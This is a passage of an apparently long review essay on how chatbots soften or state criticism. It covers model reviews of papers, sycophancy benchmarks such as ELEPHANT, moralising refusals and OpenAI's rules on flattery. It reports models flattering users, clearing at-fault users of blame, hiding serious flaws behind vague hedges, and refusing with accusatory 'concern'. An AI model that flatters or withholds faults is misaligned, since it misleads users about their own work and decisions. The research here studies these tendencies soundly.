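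| Conference's decision | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 4.0 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Poster | 5.33 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Talk | 6.5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Gemini was more generous than people with all three groups of papers. GPT-5.4 and Claude didn't differ significantly from people on rejected papers and posters. They rated the best papers lower than people did, whereas one would expect a flattering reviewer to rate them higher.

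The lower ratings that GPT-5.4 and Claude gave the best papers don't necessarily mean the models are harsh. The conference chose papers for talks partly because the original human reviewers had rated them highly. A new group of reviewers would probably have rated the same papers somewhat lower too, since the original ratings were high partly by luck. The models also never used 0 or 10, which brings extreme ratings closer to the middle.

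Ratings also don't show how a reviewer worded the criticism, since a model could rate a paper 4 and describe its faults very gently. The study's prompt told the models to be "positive and constructive" when summarising a paper, so the tone of the summaries wouldn't show how the models write by default.

### Which faults reviewers mention

Fichtl and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to divide each review into separate points, and found a median of 36 in GPT-5's reviews and 11 in human reviews. GPT-5 raised 46% of the human criticisms that were essential to a paper's conclusions, but only 12% of the minor ones. When the researchers compared equal numbers of criticisms, GPT-5 overlapped with human reviewers about as much as they overlapped with each other. These results are evidence against the idea that models generally avoid serious criticism, but Llama and Qwen raised only 22% and 26% of the essential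 criticisms.

Almost every weakness in the models' reviews came with a recommendation. As in teachers' paired comments, each suggestion places a further demand on the writer. About 60% of GPT-5's recommendations were for new experiments or analyses, compared with 36% of people's. People more often asked for a clearer explanation or a rewritten passage. A new experiment may take an author weeks, compared with a few minutes to clarify a sentence.

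Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, found other differences between human and model reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2025. People more often criticised a paper's contribution or the way it framed its problem, while models emphasised explanation and explicit argument more. Telling a researcher that her problem isn't important threatens her face more than telling her that a parameter is missing, so the human criticisms were probably more threatening on average. A prompt that directed the models towards the concerns of expert reviewers narrowed some of the gaps but mostly strengthened the models' existing tendencies.

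Yang and colleagues also analysed reviewers' questions and found that people's questions more often pointed towards an improvement. In a letter to a colleague, such a question might be a tactful way to suggest a change. But ICLR's review form has a separate section for questions, so reviewers have to write some whether or not they want to be tactful. A study that counted every question in these reviews as negative politeness would partly be measuring the effect of the form.

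## Hedged advice and blunt refusals

Besides commenting on essays and papers, chatbots assess what their users have done or want to do, for example when someone asks for advice about a quarrel or requests something the model won't provide. Studies report that models soften their advice much more than people do, but refuse requests plainly and often add that the request was wrong.

### Advice that protects the user's face

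*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines social sycophancy as the excessive preservation of a user's face, which a model can do even when no fact is in dispute. Earlier tests of sycophancy checked whether a model agrees with a user's false statement, so they missed cases like the paper's example of a man who left his rubbish hanging on a tree branch in a park with no bins. He stated nothing false, but asked an online forum whether he had done wrong. Readers told him that he had, while GPT-4o told him that he hadn't and called his intention to clean up "commendable".

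Their test, called ELEPHANT, used 3,027 requests for personal advice that earlier studies had collected along with human answers. It also used 4,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers decide who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in half the posts. Eight models responded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and GPT-4o served as the model annotator. The table gives the average results for the advice requests.

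| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user or expresses empathy | 76% | 22% |
| Uses indirect language | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 90% | 60% |

The models found no fault with an average of 42% of the forum writers whom readers had blamed. To check GPT-4o's labels, three people familiar with the project labelled 150 responses for each behaviour. GPT-4o matched their majority label at least 83% of the time, with a kappa of at least 0.65.

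In *ELEPHANT* (2026), Cheng, Yu and colleagues revised the test and ran it on 11 models, adding GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen model. They dropped the measure of coping advice, but the main results barely changed. Models used indirect language in 84% of responses, compared with 21% for people, and offered validation in 72%, compared with 22%.

The annotator labeled a response "indirect" if it made suggestions instead of giving instructions. "You might want to try" and even "Here are some steps you can take" counted as indirect, but "You have to stop spending money on unnecessary things" did not. In Brown and Levinson's terms, most of this is negative politeness rather than hinting, because the advice stays on record. A model could give a list of clear recommendations and still get the label for its opening line. Longer responses were also more likely to get the label, because it covered the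 whole response.

The indirectness is easy to remove. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o to be more direct where appropriate, its rate of indirect responses to the advice requests fell from 98% to about 6%, well below people's rate. The researchers had hoped the model would adjust to each case, but it became direct almost everywhere.

### Agreeing with both sides

When a model clears a user of blame, it may be giving its opinion or saving the user's face. To tell these apart, the revised test includes 1,591 conflicts told from both sides. Forum readers had judged the writer of each original post not at fault, and GPT-4o rewrote the post from the other person's point of view. The models judged whether the narrator of each version was at fault. On average, they cleared both people in 48% of the conflicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in 15%, and Llama-3-8B in 68%.

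This is better evidence of social sycophancy than a gentle tone, because a model that judges one person to be at fault should blame that person in both versions. It isn't conclusive, though, because the forum lets readers decide that nobody was at fault, while the models had no such option and could express that judgment only by clearing both people. A story can also change when the other person tells it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a language model wrote the rewritten posts, unlike the rest of their data.

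### Which kind of face a correction threatens

Cheng and colleagues say that a model protects positive face when it affirms users and negative face when it avoids correcting or challenging them. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) interpret the terms the same way in *Alignment Without Understanding*. Brown and Levinson, however, treat criticism and disagreement mainly as threats to positive face. Telling the park visitor that he was wrong to leave his rubbish threatens his wish for approval, while telling him to go back and collect it threatens his wish to be left alone.

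This changes how some of the ELEPHANT measures should be classified. Accepting a user's framing belongs with validation because it protects the user's positive face. For example, one user who had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A person disagreed with that goal, replying that fear is a valuable friend, while a model accepted it and offered strategies for becoming fearless. Indirect language and mild suggestions still protect negative face.

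The percentages don't change, since the annotator looked for particular wording and content regardless of which kind of face they protect. The definition of social sycophancy also still holds, because it needs only Goffman's general idea of face. But the correction affects what would count as an improvement. Training a model to replace "you might apologise" with "apologise" would lower its indirectness score, but users who had done nothing wrong would get the same blunt order as users who had, and nobody would hear any more criticism. In the models' advice, indirectness and accepting the user's framing were only weakly correlated (0.13), so a low score on one is weak evidence of a low score on the other.

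### Newer models and consumer websites

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four newer models on 1,000 of the posts where readers had blamed the writer. They accessed each model both through its API, the connection that developers and most researchers use, and through the company's chat website. The table shows how often GPT-4o, again the annotator, found indirect language.

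| Model | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 46% |

In Cheng and colleagues' study, the rate for top-voted human comments on similar posts was 8%. Newer models still soften their advice much more than the forum's readers do, and studies that use only the API may underestimate how much softening ordinary users see. Companies often add instructions to the models on their websites, and these may ask for warmth, but Klem and Peters couldn't tell which feature caused the difference. The websites also weren't more sycophantic on every measure. DeepSeek cleared both people in a conflict 82% of the time through the API but only 43% of the time on its website, while the other three models did so more often on their websites.

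GPT-4o looks less reliable as an annotator in this study than in the original one. Two people labelled 100 of the responses and found indirect language in 26% and 30%, while GPT-4o found it in 40%. The two people agreed modestly with each other (a kappa of 0.36) and no better with GPT-4o (0.34 and 0.22). Cheng and colleagues' annotators had discussed their disagreements in a pilot round, which may explain why they did better. Even if the true rate for models in the original study were half the reported 84%, it would still be twice the human rate.

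A model used as an annotator can also miss indirectness. *Sweet Talkers* (Choi, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash on requests for romantic advice, each written in eight ways. For seven of the eight, human annotators found indirectness in GPT-5 Mini's first responses more often than Gemini did, by 41 to 56 percentage points. Claude 3 Haiku, by contrast, found too much. Differences between studies may therefore come as much from the annotators as from the models being tested. Grammatical form alone made no systematic difference to the responses, although Choi and colleagues had expected questions to get different responses from statements or commands.

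### Refusals without hedges

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models, counting a model with reasoning and the same model without it as two. In 77% of the 3,200 responses, the model did not do what the user had asked, and the researchers analysed how it worded these replies. They used GPT-5.5 as the annotator, after checking it against 100 responses that two of the researchers had coded by hand.

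They sorted the refusals by the reason the model gave. In the invented examples below, the bus-lane planner has asked a chatbot to alter the accident figures.

| Reason given | Share of refusals | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 70% | "I won't change the figures. That would mislead the council." |
| None | 23% | "I can't help with that." |
| The model's rules | 6% | "My guidelines don't allow me to alter official data." |
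| Inability | 1% | "I don't have access to the accident records." |

In about 90% of the refusals, the model explicitly said it would not or could not do the task. None contained a hedge, which Li, Wang and colleagues defined narrowly as wording that weakens the refusal itself, such as "I don't think I can do this". A "might" in a later suggestion wouldn't count.

A model can refuse a request explicitly without criticising it, for example by saying "I can't help with that." Giving a reason often makes a refusal easier to accept, because it puts the cause outside the request. Someone who can't come to dinner because she has to work isn't criticising the host. But when the reason is ethical, the problem is the request itself. In 13 of the 16 models, between 55% and 91% of refusals explicitly described the request or its purpose as wrong.

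Such refusals are the clearest cases of bald on-record criticism in the research on language models. The model states its verdict directly and without hedging, and the verdict concerns something the user wants to do, which makes it more personal than criticism of a weak paragraph. Many models did soften the outcome, offering other help in 55% of refusals and providing some in 39%. Such an offer gives the user another option but doesn't withdraw the criticism.

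Apologies, a standard form of negative politeness, have almost disappeared from refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Their models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%. GPT-4o usually apologised without giving a reason, often in the same stock sentence, while GPT-5.3 usually gave an ethical reason and no apology. The trend is probably real, because apologies are easy to identify and the annotator's labels for them closely matched the human labels (a kappa of 0.93).

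### When concern is an insult

Expressions of sympathy normally count as positive politeness. But if the planner asked a colleague to alter the accident figures and she replied, "I'm worried about you. Have you thought of talking to someone?", he might well take it as an insult, because her reply implies that only a troubled person would ask for such a thing.

Li, Wang and colleagues found similar replies to requests involving violence or sexual crimes. In one refusal, Claude Sonnet 3.7 raised the possibility that the user had thoughts of harming others and continued, "I strongly encourage you to speak with a mental health professional". This could help someone who does have such thoughts, but to anyone else it is an accusation phrased as support, and may threaten positive face more than a plain "that would be wrong". The annotator labelled both kinds of concern as empathy, so a high rate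 of empathy doesn't necessarily mean a model is protecting users' face.

Requests about suicide and self-harm drew the most concern and the least disapproval, but about 40% of those refusals still described the request as wrong. The researchers contrast this with clinical guidance, which recommends a non-judgemental attitude. They also point out that these users may already feel ashamed. They didn't ask users how any of the refusals made them feel.

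### Why the two styles differ

Five models appear in both lines of research, so the contrast can't come only from testing different models. The table compares these models' refusals of harmful requests with their API responses to users whom the forum had blamed.

| Model | Advice with indirect language | Explicit refusals | Refusals calling the request wrong | Refusals with an apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
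| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 98% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 75% | 98% | 61% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 80% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 96% | 78% | 0% |

The contrast is sharpest in GPT-5.3. GPT-4o protected the user's face in both situations, apologising for nearly every refusal and rarely criticising the request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 softened their advice in only a third of cases, still about four times the human rate.

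The studies also selected responses differently, which exaggerates the contrast. Li, Wang and colleagues examined only the wording of refusals, so in most cases the model had already treated the request as unacceptable. The advice figures include every response, even those that approved of the user's behaviour and contained no criticism. The two measures also differ. A refusal that ended "You might consider collecting more data instead" would count as unhedged in the refusal study but probably as indirect in ELEPHANT.

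Models may refuse more bluntly than they advise partly because the conduct is more serious. Brown and Levinson's formula predicts more redress in refusals, because telling a user that he wants to do something harmful should threaten his face more than telling him he was rude to his sister. But Brown and Levinson also expect bluntness when clarity matters more than the hearer's feelings, and a refusal is a better safeguard if the user can't take it for a "maybe". The evidence is mixed. Models used indirect language less often with users whom readers had blamed (65%) than in general advice (84%), so they do become plainer about wrongdoing. Refusals about sexual and violent harm were the most explicit, but they weren't the most disapproving.

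Training may encourage models to use indirect language and offer validation. Cheng and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in datasets that developers use to train models. When users asked for advice, 58% of preferred answers used indirect language, compared with 54% of rejected ones, and 38% offered validation, compared with 33%. These differences are statistically significant but small next to the gap of more than 60 percentage points between models and people. Repeated training might still amplify a slight preference.

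HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that increased the weight on pleasing in Murthy and colleagues' experiments, has separate "helpful" and "harmless" parts. The figures below are the shares of answers with each feature.

| Part of the dataset | Feature | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Accepts the user's framing | 79% | 60% |
| Helpful | Uses indirect language | 45% | 51% |
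| Harmless | Accepts the user's framing | 31% | 49% |
| Harmless | Uses indirect language | 49% | 31% |

A model trained on these choices would learn to go along with users who want help and to challenge users who ask for something harmful. This fits the contrast in what models say, but it doesn't explain their tone, because indirect language did better in the harmless part of the dataset and slightly worse in the helpful part. The dataset also dates from 2022, when refusals still came with apologies. Developers now have written rules on flattery and refusals. Li, Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had dropped apologies deliberately.

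The requests also differ. People who ask for advice usually tell a story about themselves, with feelings a model can validate and excuses it can accept, while a harmful request is often just an instruction. Yet the advice-seekers have asked for a verdict, which Brown and Levinson would expect to make bluntness more acceptable, while users who make harmful requests get a judgement they didn't ask for. A fairer comparison would use the same misconduct in both forms, such as "I changed the accident figures. Was that wrong?" and "Change the accident figures for me", and have people respond to both.

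The human baselines are also weak. Readers of "Am I the Asshole?" are strangers whose standard verdict is worded as an insult, so they are probably blunter than a friend would be. Li, Wang and colleagues collected no human refusals, and instead compared models with earlier research on how people refuse, much of which concerns ordinary invitations, favours and offers. Someone asked to help with a serious crime might well refuse without the apology they would give for missing a dinner.

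## How readers respond to polite and direct criticism

If a chatbot softens its review of the bus-lane memo, the planner may like the chatbot more and be more willing to add the comparison streets. His idea of how bad the memo is may also become more or less accurate. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, he could like the review and accept every suggestion but still believe that the memo needs only minor edits. Researchers have often measured whether people like a polite critic, but most research on whether people understand polite criticism concerns human speakers.

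### Liking the critic

In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots*, Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks (2025) gave 284 university students a dialogue in which a student receives feedback. The feedback was either polite or direct, and came from either a chatbot or a human teacher. Participants rated the polite critic higher on benevolence and on communion, which is roughly warmth towards others. They rated the direct critic higher on agency, which is how capable and assertive someone seems.

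The researchers had expected politeness to make a chatbot seem more trustworthy, which they measured as expertise, integrity and benevolence. Participants rated the chatbot as less benevolent than the teacher, which the researchers hadn't expected. So polite wording can make a chatbot seem kinder, but readers may still give it less credit for good intentions than they would a person.

Zhang and Liu (2025), in *Can AI Be a Good Assistant in Parent-Child Communication?*, asked 103 college students to rate two replies to a teenage girl who wanted a miniskirt. In one, a group of professors and students told her that the skirt "isn't age-appropriate just yet" and that she should wear long biker shorts under it if she insisted. In the other, ChatGPT praised her creativity and suggested looking for a compromise. Participants rated the human reply as more honest (an average of 6.29, against 5.83)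 and ChatGPT's as more supportive (6.19, against 5.48). They found the two about equally polite. The honesty score partly measures directness, since it was based in part on whether the parent was willing to speak his or her mind. Because the study used only one reply of each kind, the differences may also reflect these two replies more than a general difference between people and chatbots.

Readers like only some kinds of warmth. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 people in three studies read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The researchers reduced 30 statements to eight, which fell into three groups. The table shows how strongly each group correlated with readers' opinions of the chatbot in the second and third studies.

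| Facet | Example statement | Trust | Intention to use | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | "Was enthusiastic about the conversation" | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.29, 0.32 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Obsequiousness | "Appeared eager to please A" | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.18, −0.23 | −0.27, −0.33 |
| Uncritical agreement | "Supported A's viewpoint" | −0.01, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.07 | −0.08, 0.00 |

Excitement and obsequiousness would both usually count as positive politeness, but readers trusted a chatbot more if it seemed excited and less if it seemed obsequious. The correlations are modest, and they don't show whether the impression or the trust came first. A reader who already distrusts a chatbot may see flattery where another reader sees excitement. One of the statements used to measure obsequiousness refers to "excessive flattery", so anyone who agrees with it is already expressing disapproval.

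The row for uncritical agreement suggests that a chatbot loses little trust by questioning what a user says. But these readers were judging somebody else's conversation, and people may mind more when a chatbot questions their own views. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini and another 198 use it for feedback on their own emails. Each person used one of four versions. One was told to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions about its manner.

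Participants rated the first version, which the researchers call objective, as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with people a good deal. The versions differed in content as well as tone, so participants may have disliked the objective version's opinions more than its tone.

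### Accepting the criticism

People may still use criticism from a critic they like less. In Naveed and Fain's writing study, participants wrote one email to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and another to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They had to ask the chatbot for feedback at least twice before submitting each final email. A language model then graded the drafts from 0 to 5 and was not told which chatbot the writer had used. The final emails didn't differ significantly in quality, although people who used the objective chatbot lengthened their drafts more than those who used the mildly sycophantic one. The study could have missed a small difference in quality because it had only about 50 people per chatbot and the emails were short.

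The best evidence that politeness helps people accept correction comes from Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*. They asked 158 people to imagine planning something unwise, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. GPT-4o then wrote a correction in one of three styles:

- **Direct:** "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese."
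- **Polite:** "I respect your choice, but have you considered trying a lighter meal".
- **Verbal leakage**, in which the chatbot starts to blurt out a criticism and then corrects itself: "you're going for something that might not... uh, support a balanced lifestyle".

Each participant saw one style in two situations, rated the message from 1 to 7, and described in their own words how it had affected their plan. One of the researchers sorted these answers without knowing which style each person had seen.

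| Response | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| No effect on the plan | 52% | 27% | 40% |
| Would change the plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite style reduced anger by 0.70 standard deviations and the sense of a threat to freedom by 0.77 compared with the direct style, and it raised persuasiveness by 0.81. These are fairly large effects for a change of style. Still, the direct chatbot made few people very angry, and the polite one's average persuasiveness rating was below the scale's midpoint.

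Some people who saw the direct style understood the criticism but rejected it. One wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". This is reactance, the urge to resist when someone seems to be limiting one's freedom, and it fits Brown and Levinson's idea of a threat to negative face.

Many participants found the polite chatbot dull, calling it "bland" or "generic". One described its response as mild and expected to forget it, and another had expected the chatbot "to call out how bad it is" to look at a screen before bed. But participants reported that all three styles made them stop and think to about the same degree, so the dullness may not have mattered much, at least within an eight-minute experiment.

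The messages differed in content as well as tone. The direct ones were bare orders, while some of the polite ones included a reason, for example that a meal with vegetables would be healthier. A plain criticism with a reason might have done better. In the scenarios, participants had already decided to eat better or travel more sustainably, so the chatbot was only reminding them of their own plans. The results probably apply more to suggestions such as "add some comparison streets" than to a verdict that is new to the planner.

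People can also reject a correction because they think it is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* describes a person who dismissed a chatbot's direct correction about overfitting (fitting a statistical model too closely to its training data). The person didn't make the suggested code changes and later rated the chatbot unreliable for insisting on the point. Gentler wording might have avoided some irritation, but a better explanation would probably have helped more.

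### Understanding how bad the work is

Students' reactions to teachers' comments show how softened criticism can mislead. Of the 14 college students Treglia interviewed, nine preferred softened comments, three preferred plain ones and two didn't mind. One student, Yvette, recognised the "maybe" in "maybe you need to add a second quote here" as tactful, but also took it to mean "I don't have to". Another, Kim, recognised the tact in "I think 'separate' is a more precise word", but treated the comment as a firm judgement because he was sure that his teacher knew it was the better word.

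Overall, Treglia's students reported understanding plain and softened comments equally well, and none doubted their teachers' sincerity. In Hyland and Hyland's earlier study, however, six students learning English misunderstood some softened comments and thought the praise before a criticism was too obvious a device to be sincere. Treglia suggests that those students may have received too much praise, which made up 44% of their teachers' comments, compared with 22% in her study. Her explanation is plausible, but the two studies included only 20 students in total, too few to settle the matter.

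Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, tested how people interpret particular hedges by giving 112 students statements containing "possibly" or "probably". Some were neutral, such as a forecast of snow in Scotland, while others were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have probably made a big mistake". Students judged how well each of ten probabilities, from 10% to 100%, matched what the speaker might be thinking. The table gives the median of the best-matching probabilities.

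| Word | Neutral statement | Criticism or imposition |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly | 55% | 74% |
| Probably | 66% | 85% |

The students seem to have allowed for tact. But a friend is also more likely to know whether you have made a mistake than whether it will snow next week, which could explain part of the difference.

The same researchers addressed this problem in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006). They asked 810 people in France to imagine a doctor telling them they would "possibly" soon suffer from insomnia, or from deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France, and everyone in the final sample considered deafness the worse news. Participants estimated what probability the doctor had in mind and said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of doubt or tact.

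| Condition | Took "possibly" as tact | Probability if doubt | Probability if tact | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 17% | 57% | 71% | 59% |
| Deafness | 60% | 55% | 74% | 67% |

People thought deafness more probable than insomnia mainly because more of them took the hedge as tact. For deafness, about 40% took it as doubt and put the probability at 55%, while 60% took it as tact and put it at 74%, which gives an overall figure of about 66%. The overall figure for insomnia is 59%. The 295 people who took the hedge as doubt in both cases gave almost identical probabilities, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. Someone who reads "your conclusion might not hold" may also take the hedge as tact and assume that the conclusion is probably wrong. If the reviewer was in fact unsure, that reader will be too pessimistic.

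Readers also sometimes take "some" as a polite way of saying "all". In *When some is actually all* (Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert, 2009), 53 students imagined that the five other members of a poetry club had discussed their poem. When one member reported that "some people loved your poem", 17% of the students thought it possible that everyone had loved it. When the member reported that "some people hated your poem", 42% thought it possible that everyone had hated it. The other 58% ruled this out, and they would have been wrong if the speaker had said "some" instead of "all" to spare their feelings.

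A second experiment tested whether this depended on whose feelings were at stake. 120 students rated how likely a speaker would be to say that "some people" hated a chili or a group trip if all six people had hated it. On a ten-point scale, the average was 5.6 when the listener had cooked the chili or organised the trip, compared with 4.1 when all six had loved it. When someone else was responsible, the averages were 4.3 and 3.9, which was not a reliable difference. The students therefore allowed for tact mainly when the criticism was aimed at the listener.

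Making this allowance takes effort. *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts* found that people take longer to interpret a polite "some" as "possibly everyone", and find it harder, although that broad meaning is normally the easier one. A speaker's delivery can help listeners. Across eight experiments, *Some but not all dispreferred turn markers help to interpret scalar terms* found that a long pause before the statement was a better cue than starting with "well". A written review has no such pauses, so its reader has to rely on the words alone.

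*The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, a review of this research, warns that misreading polite language can be dangerous in an aircraft emergency or when a patient is choosing a treatment. Such misunderstandings are also more likely when the stakes are high. A bus-lane memo is less urgent, but the council could still spend a lot of money because somebody read "might not hold" as a minor objection.

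### Correcting for softness

A reader who expects criticism to be softened can try to correct for it, by reading "might be wrong" as "is probably wrong" and "quite good" as "mediocre". There is some basis for this among human speakers. In the experiment about a friend's unreliable car and risky shares, *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) found that 51% of the speakers who meant to be tactful about the car understated the risk, compared with 14% of those who meant only to inform. But 29% of the tactful speakers overstated the car's risk, and for the shares more of them overstated the risk (35%) than understated it (26%), so a friend who always assumed the truth was worse would often be wrong.

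Readers can correct for a critic's politeness best when they know the critic's habits. If a colleague always rates memos two points too high, a reader can learn to treat her 7 as a 5. But if she gives every memo a 7, subtracting two points doesn't help the reader tell which memos are good.

The same is true of praise. If half of all memos are good, and a reviewer calls 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones "strong", a planner who hears that word from her can be 80% sure that his memo is good. If a chatbot uses the word for 95% of good memos and 90% of bad ones, the chance is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%, barely above the 50% he started with. Being sceptical of the chatbot's praise won't help him judge his memo, because the chatbot praises good and bad memos almost equally often.

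In Agostini and Picasso's study of lesson plans, every piece of model feedback contained praise, so trainees couldn't judge a plan by whether it was praised. Readers in that position have to ignore the compliments and look at the number and seriousness of the criticisms, which helps only if those vary with the quality of the work. Other models praise weak work less often than strong work, so their praise is somewhat informative.

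Readers also have to suspect that feedback has been softened before they can correct for it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most of the 24 people who worked with a sycophantic chatbot didn't notice its sycophancy. Five noticed slight differences in its responses but attributed them to things like formatting, tone or the depth of the explanations, and many credited their own prompts. The studies of "possibly" and "some" all involved human speakers, and readers may not assume that a chatbot is sparing their feelings. If they don't, they could take its hedges more literally than a colleague's and underestimate the faults in their work.

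No published experiment appears to have tested how accurately people can work out a language model's verdict from its wording. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) has a similar design. It uses a language model to rewrite comments on translations in a positive, neutral or negative tone while keeping the score, main issue and recommendation the same. But another language model, not a person, reads the comments and revises the translation. In Zhao and Hawkins's experiments, people saw a rating and picked the response that fitted it, so they didn't have to infer the rating from the wording.

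A fairly simple experiment could directly test how well writers can infer a model's verdict from a softened review. Researchers could ask the model to grade a set of memos privately and then review them without mentioning the grades. The memos' writers would guess their grades from the reviews, and another group of writers would do the same with bluntly worded versions. If the guesses from the softened reviews were consistently two points too high, writers could learn to adjust for the softening. If those guesses hardly rose and fell with the grades, the softening would have removed the verdict from the reviews.

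## What developers ask of their models when they criticise

How much a chatbot softens its criticism depends partly on what its developer wants. Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. These rules are good evidence of the tone a developer intends, but weaker evidence of the tone users get.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, with short examples of good and bad answers (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI has since revised it, most recently in August 2026. The company's *Model Release Notes* do not list the Spec's rule on flattery among the main changes.

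### What OpenAI's rules leave room for

Under OpenAI's rule on flattery, a model that critiques someone's work should be a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks about a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. OpenAI rejects an all-praise answer for not mentioning the syllable count.

The answer OpenAI approves is also very gentle. Four of its seven sentences are praise. It mentions the syllables in a subordinate clause and adds that breaking the pattern is "perfectly fine for a modern haiku". Its other suggestion begins "If I were to suggest anything, it might be". The rule therefore allows a lot of positive and negative politeness, as long as the user hears about the fault.

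In another example, a user asks about a definition of the American electoral college and calls it "kind of bad". OpenAI rejects "I wouldn't change a thing" as sycophantic. The bluntest of the three answers agrees with the user and calls the definition "lacking", but never specifies what to add. OpenAI labels it "Not constructive". The approved answer calls the definition accurate and lists what a longer one could include.

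A blunt reply can also break OpenAI's rules. In one example, a user is still grieving for a father who died the year before and thinks friends are tired of hearing about it. OpenAI rejects a reply telling the user that the friends "probably are" tired of it and that the user can either dwell on the loss or move forward. The reply may be true, but OpenAI faults it for ignoring how the user feels.

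OpenAI also gives each rule a level of authority. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model can adjust guideline-level defaults, such as tone, to suit the conversation, but it should depart from user-level defaults, such as truthfulness, only when someone explicitly tells it to. The table matches the rules relevant to criticism with Brown and Levinson's strategies.

| Rule | Level | Effect on the strategies |
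|---|---|---|
| Don't flatter | User | Limits positive politeness that replaces criticism |
| Don't tell white lies | User | Rules out false praise |
| Don't withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | User | Rules out silence about a serious fault, and probably hints that the user would miss |
| Don't sugar-coat or overly soften | User | Limits redress of both kinds, without setting an amount |
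| Avoid excessive hedging, and apologise only once | Guideline | Limits negative politeness |
| Be clear and direct | Guideline | Discourages off-record criticism |
| Be warm, without being saccharine | Guideline | Encourages some positive politeness |
| Sound like a colleague, not a close friend | Guideline | Limits positive politeness that presumes closeness |
| Don't be condescending | Guideline | Favours silence about trivial faults |

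Brown and Levinson's scheme puts sincere and false praise in the same category, so a coder who counts compliments can't tell whether a model is following the ban on white lies without also knowing whether the work deserved the praise.

The rule on hedging is similarly complicated, because OpenAI discourages stock phrases such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution" but tells models to hedge when they lack confidence in an answer. "The conclusion might not hold" could therefore follow the rules or break them, depending on whether the model is actually uncertain.

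The rule against condescension covers pointing out trivial faults. If a user calls Massachusetts their favourite state, OpenAI doesn't want the model to reply that it is technically a commonwealth. The model should still mention the missing comparison in the bus-lane memo, because saying nothing would leave the planner with a false idea of what the figures show.

Users can switch off many of these defaults. For instance, OpenAI says a model should generally go along with a user who asks it to "roast" them. A company that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model can also override defaults, and its users may not know it has.

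### A complete criticism in gentle words

A chatbot can follow a rule against false praise or vagueness and still be tactful. Suppose the planner gives a chatbot his memo and the accident figures for the whole town, and the chatbot recognises the flaw. It could write either of these replies.

| Reply | Wording |
|---|---|
| A | "Your chart is easy to read, and the council will want an answer to this question. The figures don't show that the lane made the street safer, though, because accidents fell by just as much across the town. Would you have time to add a few streets without a bus lane?" |
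| B | "Your chart is easy to read, and the council will want an answer to this question. It might be worth thinking a little more about the wider context. Would you have time to take another look?" |

Both replies open with the same praise and end with a question, so they sound about equally kind. Without the praise and the question, reply A still contains a description of the flaw and the reason for it. Reply B contains only a suggestion to think about context, which the planner could follow by adding a paragraph on the history of the bus network.

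Reply A fits OpenAI's rules if the chart really is easy to read. Reply B doesn't, because the chatbot noticed a serious flaw and withheld it. A third reply containing only A's middle sentence would also state the criticism fully. The rules don't firmly settle whether A or this balder version is better, because OpenAI asks for both warmth and directness.

### Anthropic's aims for Claude

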